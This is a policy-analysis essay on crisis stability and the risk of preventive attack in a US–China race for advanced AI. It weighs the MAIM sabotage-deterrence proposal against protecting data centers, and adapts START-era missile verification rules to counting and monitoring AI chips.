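Suppose that a state would lose c by striking first, and that doing so would prevent an enemy attack in which it would lose L. If the state believes that the enemy will attack with probability p, it does better by striking first when p is greater than c/L. With c = 40 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.4. If the state protects itself well enough to cut L to 50, the threshold rises to 0.8. It can then wait even if it thinks an attack is more likely than not, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to fear a first strike. Strategists use the term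 crisis stability to mean that neither side gains by striking first when war seems likely.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960, shows that mutual fear between two calculating opponents need not build until one attacks. Suppose each knows there is a 10 percent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each strikes first only if the chance of being attacked exceeds its threshold. If both thresholds are 40 percent, neither strikes, and since both know that, neither has to fear that the other will strike out of fear. If one side's threshold is 5 percent, it strikes at once, without any spiral of fear.

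A spiral needs people or machinery that become somewhat more likely to attack when they sense danger, such as nervous commanders or imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example was a system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. When an attack seems more likely, commanders require less evidence before they respond, so they are more likely to start a war over a false alarm. The other side sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence. In a simplified model, each side's chance of attacking is 2 percent plus a fraction b of the other side's chance. Both then settle at 2/(1 − b) percent, which is 4 percent if b is 0.5 and 20 percent if b is 0.9.

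Schelling thought an agreement to raise the standard of evidence would be hard to enforce, because neither side can reliably see what standard the other is using. The two sides could instead make surprise attacks visibly harder, or improve both warning systems, with the richer side perhaps paying for the poorer side's.

### Why AI mainly raises the risk of preventive attack

A preemptive attack aims to get ahead of an enemy attack that seems imminent, while a preventive attack aims to avoid a worse balance of power later. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers preventive attack the most relevant danger in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people.

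Bombing a rival's data centers is a poor way to preempt an attack on one's own, unless the attack would use cyberweapons that run in those data centers, because the missiles or drones for a physical attack are somewhere else. But bombing could slow a rival about to gain a lasting advantage. To avoid permanent inferiority, a state falling behind might accept the losses that attacking now would bring, even if its rival had no plans to attack anyone.

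Let q be the chance, as the trailing state sees it, that its rival's project will succeed and cost it D. Let C be the cost of striking, including retaliation, and e the share of the loss that a strike would prevent. Striking pays when

q > C / (e × D)

With C = 40, D = 200 and e = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. If the leader protects its compute so well that e falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 1 and striking is never worthwhile.

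Every number in this formula is a guess. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players' willingness to consider destabilizing options depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though he admits that AI companies seeking investment have an incentive to exaggerate it.

D may be smaller than a frightened government might assume. In another chapter of the same volume, James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would still protect the rival's arsenal, and nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. China might also be content to follow closely and copy what American companies develop, and then destroying those companies' data centers would be self-defeating.

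In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider war unlikely overall. They think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A trailing country therefore has reason to protect its compute, so hardening is not good evidence that it plans to seek dominance.

### The case for leaving data centers exposed

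In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, because the rival might control the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

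The threat of sabotage is credible only because AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by the director of the Center for AI Safety and a colleague (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), lists the weak points: data centers are so large and hot that they are hard to build underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the chip supply for months or years. A government that knows sabotage may wreck its companies' investment has a reason to slow down or negotiate.

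Under MAIM, sabotage would start small and grow more severe only if the rival kept going. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, lists the possible steps. They start with cyberattacks, followed by anonymous sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons, including high-altitude explosions that would damage electronics across much of a continent. A state that escalates slowly shows how worried it is and gives its rival several chances to stop.

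Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also put large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Remote siting also lowers C, which makes a strike more tempting. If C falls from 40 to 20, the threshold in the earlier example drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Remote siting still reduces expected deaths if strikes become three times as likely but each kills a tenth as many people.

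Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, in which a state places likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. That would turn the residents into hostages, and under the laws of war governments are supposed to keep military targets away from dense populations where they can.

On this view, hardening a data center resembles building a missile defense. During the Cold War, many strategists worried that a superpower able to block retaliation would be more willing to attack. Similarly, a state whose AI projects were safe from sabotage might be more willing to race. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project anyway, refused inspections and continued despite minor sabotage, they think its rivals would have ample confirmation that it was hostile.

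MAIM's main attraction is that it gives a frightened state an option short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race creates this fear with or without MAIM. Hardening could push a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, to outright preventive war if it took away the country's hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### The case for protecting them

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, recommends nearly the reverse in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. He also wants both to protect their compute through concealment, dispersal, hardening, active defense and redundancy, so that a strike would achieve too little to be worth a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI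 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, as a way to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, as Wohlstetter had wanted in the 1950s, but MAIM needs both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM as retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, in which a state disrupts a dangerous project before it is complete. The comparison makes their logic clearer but less reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China and the United States both have them.

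Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the two countries as a game. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike worsens the outcome. Protection could change the result by making sabotage less rewarding. In Root's model, shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can also create conditions for cooperation.

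Mazarr's argument depends on AI advancing in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to stop a rival. The argument would be much weaker if AI systems took over most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

### Objections to MAIM

Much of the criticism of MAIM comes from a few people. Mueller and Mazarr wrote an early critique with Iskander Rehman, and Delaney wrote another with Peter Wildeford. The number of critical articles is therefore weak evidence of how strong the objections are.

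The most common complaint is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies are approaching this point gradually. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can improve a finished model in ways they did not foresee. A rival might have very little time to act once it was sure that someone had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

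Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example only partly supports the argument, because a national blackout would be obvious, while a rival would have to judge the state of AI research from spies, intercepted messages and satellite pictures.

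Better inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot convincingly threaten to enforce a line it cannot monitor. Espionage might provide a start, since AI companies are not hard to spy on. But until better monitoring replaced it, each side would rely on the kind of unreliable warning system that drives Schelling's spiral. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

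Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one training run might take a single raid, but delaying a country by a year or more would require hitting several dozen sites. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

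A delay might be enough, though. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. With a gap that small, an attack that set the leader back by a year would put the attacker ahead, unless the victim retaliated in kind.

Even effective sabotage may not deter a government from racing. As Rehman and colleagues pointed out, a government that stops its AI program gives up the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it may as well race and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose a project costs K and success is worth G. Racing is worthwhile unless the probability of successful sabotage is above 1 − K/G. If K is a tenth of G, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter the government.

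Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat forces the racing state to spend heavily on hardening. If that raised K to three-tenths of G, sabotage would have to work only 70 percent of the time, which still looks hard to achieve with cyberattacks and cut cables. MIRI concludes that the threatening state would have to go further and punish its rival by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to end in a general war.

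The target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mueller expects American and Chinese military power to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but thinks a state might get away with small or deniable ones. This is the hardest problem for MAIM, because the attacks a state could carry out most safely are also the least likely to stop a major project.

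Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that most people considered missile strikes on data centers unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would adapt. The wars of 2026 have partly confirmed that prediction. Ukraine attacked sites that held AI supercomputers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country. But the attackers in these wars were already fighting, and none of them was trying to prevent superintelligence. Delaney notes that Chinese strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

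Delaney also estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after such an attack to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The result is 15 percent if each estimate is ten points lower and 39 percent if each is ten points higher. His original estimates also imply a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down.

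### Second-strike force or weapon under construction?

These arguments depend on what a large AI data center most resembles. Mazarr treats compute somewhat like a second-strike force, which each side should be able to keep because both are calmer when neither fears losing it. MAIM's supporters treat a frontier AI project like a decisive weapon under construction, so in their view protecting it helps the owner finish it. Switching from one comparison to the other reverses most of the practical advice. Several rows of the table draw on Delaney's recommendations for people who favor MAIM and for people who would rather see the United States race.

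| Decision | Compute as a second-strike force | Compute as a decisive weapon under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the largest campuses? | Yes, so that a strike gains little | No, because the owner could then race safely |
| Develop training across many sites? | Yes | No, because it makes sabotage harder |
| Where to build? | Wherever defenses are strongest | On remote land, so that sabotage kills few people |
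| Adopt the highest level of cybersecurity? | Yes | No, so that rivals can see progress and disrupt it without missiles |
| How to answer sabotage? | Threaten severe retaliation | Negotiate a joint slowdown |

Following the advice to avoid top-level cybersecurity would be especially harmful. A company that leaves its network open to Chinese intelligence also leaves it open to criminals and smaller states, which might steal the weights too.

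Compute doesn't closely resemble either bombers and missiles or an unfinished weapon. Bombers and missiles deter attack by threatening retaliation, which data centers mostly don't do. The United States and China could still devastate each other with nuclear weapons after losing every AI chip they own. A frontier training run is more like an unfinished weapon, but most compute serves customers or runs experiments, and outsiders usually can't tell what a given chip is being used for.

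A government could try to protect the compute that the armed forces, banks and hospitals need, and leave the largest training campuses exposed. An enemy would then gain less from a wartime attack on essential services, and the campuses would remain open to sabotage. The separation would be incomplete, because in an emergency the government could switch the protected chips from serving users to research. A rival might accept that 5 percent of national capacity was in bunkers for the armed forces, but it would be right to doubt the same claim about 60 percent.

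### Danger during construction

Even if finished defenses would make both sides safer, building them may prompt a rival to attack before they are complete. A worried state usually has good reason to wait, because it will learn more about whether its rival's project is dangerous. But if new defenses will soon make a strike useless, waiting means losing the option to strike.

Suppose the state believes there is a 30 percent chance that the project will cause it a loss of 200, and that it will know for certain in a year. A strike would prevent 80 percent of that loss now, but only 10 percent once the defenses are complete. Striking would itself cause the state a loss of 40. The table shows the state's expected loss under each choice.

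| Choice | No new defenses | Defenses ready in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 52 | 52 |
| Wait, and strike only if the danger proves real | 24 | 66 |
| Never strike | 60 | 60 |

If no defenses are on the way, waiting is easily the state's best choice. News that defenses will be ready in a year makes an immediate strike the best choice, although nothing about the AI project itself has changed. If the state had put the danger at 20 percent, its loss would have been 48 from striking now and 40 from never striking, so it would have let the construction go ahead. The safest time to begin protecting compute is therefore before rivals believe the race is close to being decided.

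The exposed period can be long, because large campuses can take years to build and satellites can see the construction. The public learned of plans for dispersed and underground sites in the UAE while officials were still working on them. Iran had other reasons to attack, but any state that redesigns its data centers in public will have a similar gap between when the plans become known and when the protection is in place.

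Some measures shorten that gap or draw less attention to it. A state can build blast walls and separate power supplies into new sites from the start, so that a rival has no later building program to race against. It can first store checkpoints at distant sites, stock spare transformers and arrange to use other clusters, which are quick steps and hard to see from orbit. It can also seek an agreement that both countries will strengthen their sites at the same pace.

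Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI add little offensive military power, so a rival has less reason to fear them than a missile buildup. Supporters of MAIM would answer that the danger comes from the AI project being protected. Either way, a spare electrical transformer should worry a rival much less than a bunker around the country's largest training cluster.

### How the methods change the incentives

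The three main ways of protecting fixed data centers affect a potential attacker differently.

| Method | What a successful attack would gain | What a rival sees during construction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified campuses | As much as before, but light weapons rarely succeed | Bunkers and air defenses around a known project | The attacker uses heavier weapons |
| Rapid rebuilding | A temporary advantage | Very little | A short delay may be enough |
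| Dispersed sites | A small share of capacity per site | What may look like ordinary growth | Rivals lose track of what is where |

Fortification discourages attackers who have only drones or hackers. It also removes the lower steps of the escalation ladder, so a state that can no longer disrupt a project quietly must either accept it or use weapons that could start a major war. Delaney makes this point about cybersecurity, arguing that leaving room for cyberattacks may make missile strikes less likely. Mueller adds that defenses may have little value if they leave other weak points, such as employees or the power supply.

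Rapid rebuilding is easier to reconcile with both sides of the argument. A rival could still interrupt a project that frightened it, which preserves some of MAIM's restraint, but it could not expect the damage to last. However, the value of a delay depends on how fast the race is moving. If six months could decide the outcome, a state might think a six-month delay was worth a war. A state that needed a longer delay would have to keep striking, which would make the conflict harder to contain.

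Of the four measures, dispersal most clearly makes an attack harder and riskier. A campaign against dozens of sites needs far more weapons, and no government could pass it off as an accident. If dispersal raised C from 40 to 120 in the earlier example, the threshold for striking would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, even if the campaign prevented as much of the loss as before. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that distributed or concealed data centers could let an AGI project proceed in relative secrecy, so a rival could more easily imagine a breakthrough that had not happened. A reliable count of the sites and their chips would reduce that fear, but it would also help an attacker choose targets.

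## Could mobile-missile treaty rules be used to monitor dispersed compute?

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same conflict over missiles on trucks and trains. Mobility protects a missile by hiding it from an attacker, but a treaty that limits missiles requires each side to count the other's. By 1991 the two countries had agreed on rules that let inspectors check how many mobile missiles existed without following each one. Similar rules might work for AI chips.

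### Counting missiles that move

The SALT agreements of the 1970s relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors. Satellites could easily count silos and missile submarines, which take a long time to build. They were much worse at counting missiles on trucks, because a truck might be in a shed or under trees when a satellite passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges and on-site inspections. These measures can't rule out all cheating. The United States judged verification by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

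The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union could keep building the longer-range Topol missile, but part of it looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore allowed American inspectors to watch the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk around the clock for 13 years (Reagan Library, 1987). Soviet inspectors could do the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

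Each side could also ask, up to six times a year, to see a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges over 5,500 kilometers, which the treaty did not ban. The owner had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out on their launchers, and had to keep them in view of satellites until twelve hours after the request. For banned missiles still awaiting destruction, each side had up to 48 hours after a movement ended to report it. By then, the report was of little use for targeting a missile on the road.

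START I, signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, so it needed more rules. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each side could have 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that no missile carried more. Each side could also keep up to 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers.

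Road-mobile launchers had to be based in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. The buildings there could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared. The restricted areas were inside a larger deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than Greece. Launchers could leave the deployment area only to move to another base or to disperse in a crisis.

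Every mobile missile also carried a unique identifier, which the owner had to give to the inspectors at the plant gate before a new missile left. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display some of its forces in the open. One request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers.

### How many, but not where

START I gave each side the locations of the other's bases, but not of launchers that had left them. One large warhead could destroy ten launchers at their base because they were so close together. If the launchers had scattered over a deployment area of the maximum size and the attacker had lost track of them, the attacker would have needed about 1,900 one-megaton warheads to cover the area, assuming that each destroyed launchers over 25 square miles. That is about two-fifths of the warheads the treaty allowed on ballistic missiles.

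The negotiators deliberately preserved this uncertainty. The treaty banned concealment that would impede verification but exempted cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas. After an exercise, inspectors could check at a base that the launchers there, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number. In a crisis, either side could disperse its whole force for as long as it liked and suspend inspections, notices and displays until a few days after the dispersal ended.

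With identifiers, inspectors did not have to see the whole force at once. Suppose a state declares 288 missiles and secretly adds 32, so that one in ten lacks a valid identifier. An inspector who checks 20 at random has almost a 90 percent chance of finding at least one illegal missile. But a cheating state would keep the illegal missiles away from the bases that inspectors visit. Watching the factory made it harder to build extra missiles, and inspectors could also visit suspect sites to look for secret assembly.

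The treaty rules worked because a launcher's location is out of date within hours, while a count of the whole force stays useful much longer. The United States would have needed a similar arrangement for the MX shelters, to show the Soviet Union that only one shelter in 23 held a missile while keeping secret which one.

### New START and its end

New START, which took effect in February 2011, cut the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes its monitoring rules as less costly and complex than START I's, although the treaty kept the database, notices, inspections and use of satellites. Every long-range missile and bomber now had an identifier. The owner also had to report each time it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*.

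New START dropped the inspections after exercises and the permanent watch at the Votkinsk missile factory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says that President George W. Bush's administration had agreed to end the watch and that Russia later refused to restore it. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* describes the loss of special checks on mobile missiles as one of the treaty's most serious changes. Its criticism is strongest on the factory, because watching the gate had given an independent count of new missiles. But inspectors still visited mobile-missile bases and tracked the missiles by identifier. The number of Russian facilities to inspect also fell from about 70 under START I to 35. Each side had 18 inspections a year, enough for the United States to visit about half of the 35.

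The system then broke down in stages. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notices, and the United States responded in kind. After that, each side depended mainly on its own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US government still judged that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

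New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally for another year. Trump said he wanted a "modernized" treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first.

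On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Countries that are only starting to discuss nuclear risks again are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centers soon.

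The Federation of American Scientists considers inspections between the three countries implausible in the near future. It describes a proposal called "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's fixed and mobile launchers without on-site inspectors.

### Applying the rules to chips

The missile treaties depended on simple accounting. The current number of missiles should equal the number first declared, plus those produced since, minus those destroyed. A chip agreement could use the same calculation, with a compute rule corresponding to each missile rule.

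| Rule for missiles | Possible rule for compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the factory gate | Production records from chip packaging plants, with inspectors to check them | Much of the production is in Taiwan |
| Unique identifiers | A register of chips | Chips made before the register began |
| Declared bases | Declared data centers with a stated power capacity | Small sites are easy to leave out |
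| Suspect-site inspections | Visits to undeclared buildings | Too many buildings to visit |
| Satellites | Satellites, thermal cameras and electricity data | They can't identify chips or show what the chips compute |
| Display in the open | A brief shutdown on request | Lost work |
| Warheads assigned by missile type | Computing capacity assigned by chip model | Better software gets more from each chip |

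Production records seem the most useful of these because few plants make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could compare what a packaging plant shipped with what the chip designer received and what data center owners bought. A register could then record each chip's path from the plant to its first data center, and owners would report each later sale or move.

The power capacity of a declared data center would work somewhat like START I's limit on the size of launcher shelters, because a site can't run more chips than it can power and cool. But the limit would be loose unless inspectors also knew which chips were inside. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt and Huawei's Horinger campus about 480, according to Epoch AI's figures.

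Satellites are good at finding large sites but poor at counting what is inside them. For example, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for the working buildings at Horinger is almost four times the lower end. A government with better satellites and informants might narrow the range, but it would still need access or records for a reliable count.

Undeclared sites would be harder to find. If a secret cluster could be in any of 1,000 industrial buildings, inspecting 20 of them at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If electricity records and thermal images narrowed the list to 50 buildings, the chance would rise to 40 percent. Inspections of suspect sites would therefore work best as a follow-up to other evidence.

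The closest equivalent to opening the roofs of launcher shelters would be shutting down a site's declared chips while inspectors checked whether its power use fell by the expected amount. If it fell by less, the building might contain undeclared equipment. Parking a missile in the open for half a day costs little, but shutting down a data center interrupts useful work. If the $38 billion price of a one-gigawatt site is spread over five years, a twelve-hour shutdown would cost about $10 million. A one-hour shutdown might be enough and would cost less than $1 million.

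*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six more direct and largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Using several together would make it harder to cheat by defeating just one. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

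*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes stricter rules. Countries would have to put any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips, so satellites would be almost useless for enforcing this requirement. It would also encourage countries to gather small clusters into fewer places, which would make inspection easier but give an attacker larger targets.

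*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development before they agree to stop it. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. A government that doubts this might still want the same tools to check that a rival was staying within a more modest limit. The paper lists which compute to monitor, and how, among the questions researchers still need to answer.

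### Why chips are harder to count

The Soviet Union had 321 mobile ICBMs in 1990. By the end of 2025, companies around the world had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A 1 percent counting error would have been about three missiles, but for chips it would be 200,000 H100 equivalents, about two and a half times the capacity Epoch AI found at Horinger.

Whether such an error matters depends on what the agreement limits. A hidden 1 percent would hardly change the balance between two countries that had agreed to cap their total computing capacity. But half of that could be enough to violate a ban on large training runs, since Meta's largest reported run used about 100,000 chips. The American test of detecting a significant violation in time to respond would therefore be much easier to meet for a cap on capacity than for a ban on large training runs.

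Nobody has a complete record of the chips already in use. START I began with a declaration of existing forces, which inspectors then visited, but a similar inventory of chips would miss some that owners had resold or smuggled. If capacity doubled each year and the inventory covered every new chip, the missing chips would fall to half of total capacity after one year and an eighth after three. But if software kept improving at its pre-2023 pace, those same chips could achieve eight times as much after two years.

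Governments own their missiles, but private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Inspectors might see trade secrets or customers' data, so the companies would want limits on what inspectors could examine. Ownership is concentrated enough that governments could cover most of the world's AI compute by regulating five companies, but the rest would be harder to track.

Location is a bigger problem for inspecting chip factories than it was for inspecting missiles at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union controlled the missile plant there and could let Americans watch the gate. The most important plants for American AI chips are in Taiwan, so an agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would probably object to treating Taiwan as a separate party. American inspectors would also want access to the plants in mainland China that make Huawei's chips, and Beijing may regard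 those plants as among its most sensitive.

Even a perfect count of AI chips would not show what they were doing. An extra missile violates a missile limit however its owner plans to use it, but the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Monitoring the traffic between chips could help, since pretraining usually requires large, regular exchanges of data. Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognize because much of it is inference.

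Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training across many small sites makes monitoring individual sites less effective. They still expect controls on chips to matter, because spreading out a training run does not reduce the total computation it needs.

### Which kinds of compute are easiest to monitor

The ways of protecting compute differ widely in how easily another country could find and count it.

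| Form of protection | Finding it | Counting its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fortified campuses | Easy | Fairly easy with inspectors at the gates |
| Dispersed sites | Easy for large ones, hard for small ones | Requires many visits or a random sample |
| Mobile units on land | Hard | Possible at the factory and at declared yards |
| Stored chips | Very hard | Depends on production records and sealed warehouses |

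A fortified campus is the easiest to monitor because everything enters through a few gates. Thick walls do not prevent a count if inspectors can go inside. Without inspections, burying a campus would hide the cooling equipment and building work that analysts now study in satellite images to estimate capacity. START I set a precedent by banning underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. A compute agreement could similarly let countries reinforce the roofs of their largest campuses but not bury them, or let them bury a campus only if inspectors had access.

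Dispersed sites need more inspections. Suppose an agreement allows 18 visits a year, as New START did, and one site is cheating. If there are 35 sites and inspectors choose a new random set each year, they have a 97 percent chance of visiting the cheating site at least once in five years. With 200 sites, the chance falls to 38 percent. A country that spreads its compute over more sites should therefore accept more visits, or let inspectors install monitoring devices that keep working between visits.

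Containers are the closest match to missile trucks. Each of the six modules in an Armada Orion, for example, could have its own identifier. The agreement could count every module as full, much as START I counted a missile's launch canister as full once it left the plant that loaded it. Owners could then bring a few randomly chosen modules to a declared yard for inspection, without revealing where the others were. Satellites would be even easier to monitor, because other countries can see each launch and track the satellites afterward.

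Stored chips are the hardest to find, since they use no power and give off no heat. A hundred thousand chips in racks of 72, placed side by side, would cover about 1,000 square meters, or a seventh of a soccer field, and boxes of loose chips would take up less room. START I limited the number of spare missiles and the kinds of places where they could be kept. It also required storage sites for mobile missiles to be at least 100 kilometers from the missiles' deployment areas. An agreement on compute could similarly require spare chips to be kept in sealed warehouses, well away from data centers with room to run them. Spare transformers would not need such rules.

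### Would a declaration be a target list?

Declaring the largest data centers would reveal little new, though governments will worry that declarations would help an enemy attack their sites. Epoch AI already tracks many of the largest sites from public information, and Iran has published a map of Stargate UAE. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*. They could do so partly because satellites had already found the silos. START I kept exact coordinates and site diagrams from the public, which made sense because other countries and armed groups might have used them.

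The main danger is that detailed disclosures, such as which data center runs military work or which substations supply a campus, would show an attacker where a few weapons would do the most damage. Inspectors need to count chips, which doesn't require a full plan of the power supply. An owner could show them the computing halls and an agreed measurement of total power use, and keep the rest of the electrical layout secret.

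Declaring small sites and containers could reveal their locations to an attacker who may not know about them. To keep most locations secret, a state could record the location and chip count of every site, encode each entry separately and give inspectors the codes. The codes don't reveal the entries, but if the state later changed an entry, it would no longer match its code. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the state would reveal those entries and let them visit the sites. If a state has 200 sites and has lied about ten, checking 20 gives inspectors about a two-thirds chance of finding a lie, while the other 180 locations stay secret. In 2019, researchers proposed a similar method for declaring nuclear warheads.

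The codes can't prove that the list is complete. But if a satellite found an unfamiliar data center, inspectors could ask the state to open the matching entry, and failing to produce one would be strong evidence of cheating. Chip production records would provide another check, because chips missing from the declared sites would have to be somewhere else.

Even so, secrecy would protect a data center less than it protected a missile truck. The truck could leave soon after an inspection, but a data center stays put for years, so each visit permanently removes one location from the secret list. If inspectors opened 20 entries a year and never chose the same one twice, they would know all 200 locations after ten years. The work can still move between sites, so inspectors could confirm how many sites and chips a country had without learning which site was running a particular project that day.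 That uncertainty would make the project harder to attack, but the chips would still be at known addresses.

A right to suspend inspections in a crisis would also be riskier for compute than for missiles. Under START I, either side could hide its mobile missiles without having to prove that it wasn't building more. If a country's compute capacity were doubling every year, a three-month suspension would let it add about 19 percent unseen. It could also finish a training run in that time, and a rival might see the suspension as a sign that it was doing so. An agreement could instead keep inspectors watching chip factories and let countries hide only the movement of containers and important work.

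Supporters of MAIM might want more disclosure than this. Barnett and Scher worry that a standoff based on sabotage would stay stable only if countries could see each other's projects clearly and could damage them. A state that expects an attack wants its projects hidden and protected. An agreement would therefore need to state whether its purpose is to limit compute or to keep it vulnerable, because the United States and China would probably accept monitoring more readily if the purpose were to limit compute.

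Production records would be a good place to start, because they show how many chips exist without revealing where they are. A register would be worth starting soon, because if the stock of chips doubles each year, each year of delay doubles the number that inspectors would later have to find.
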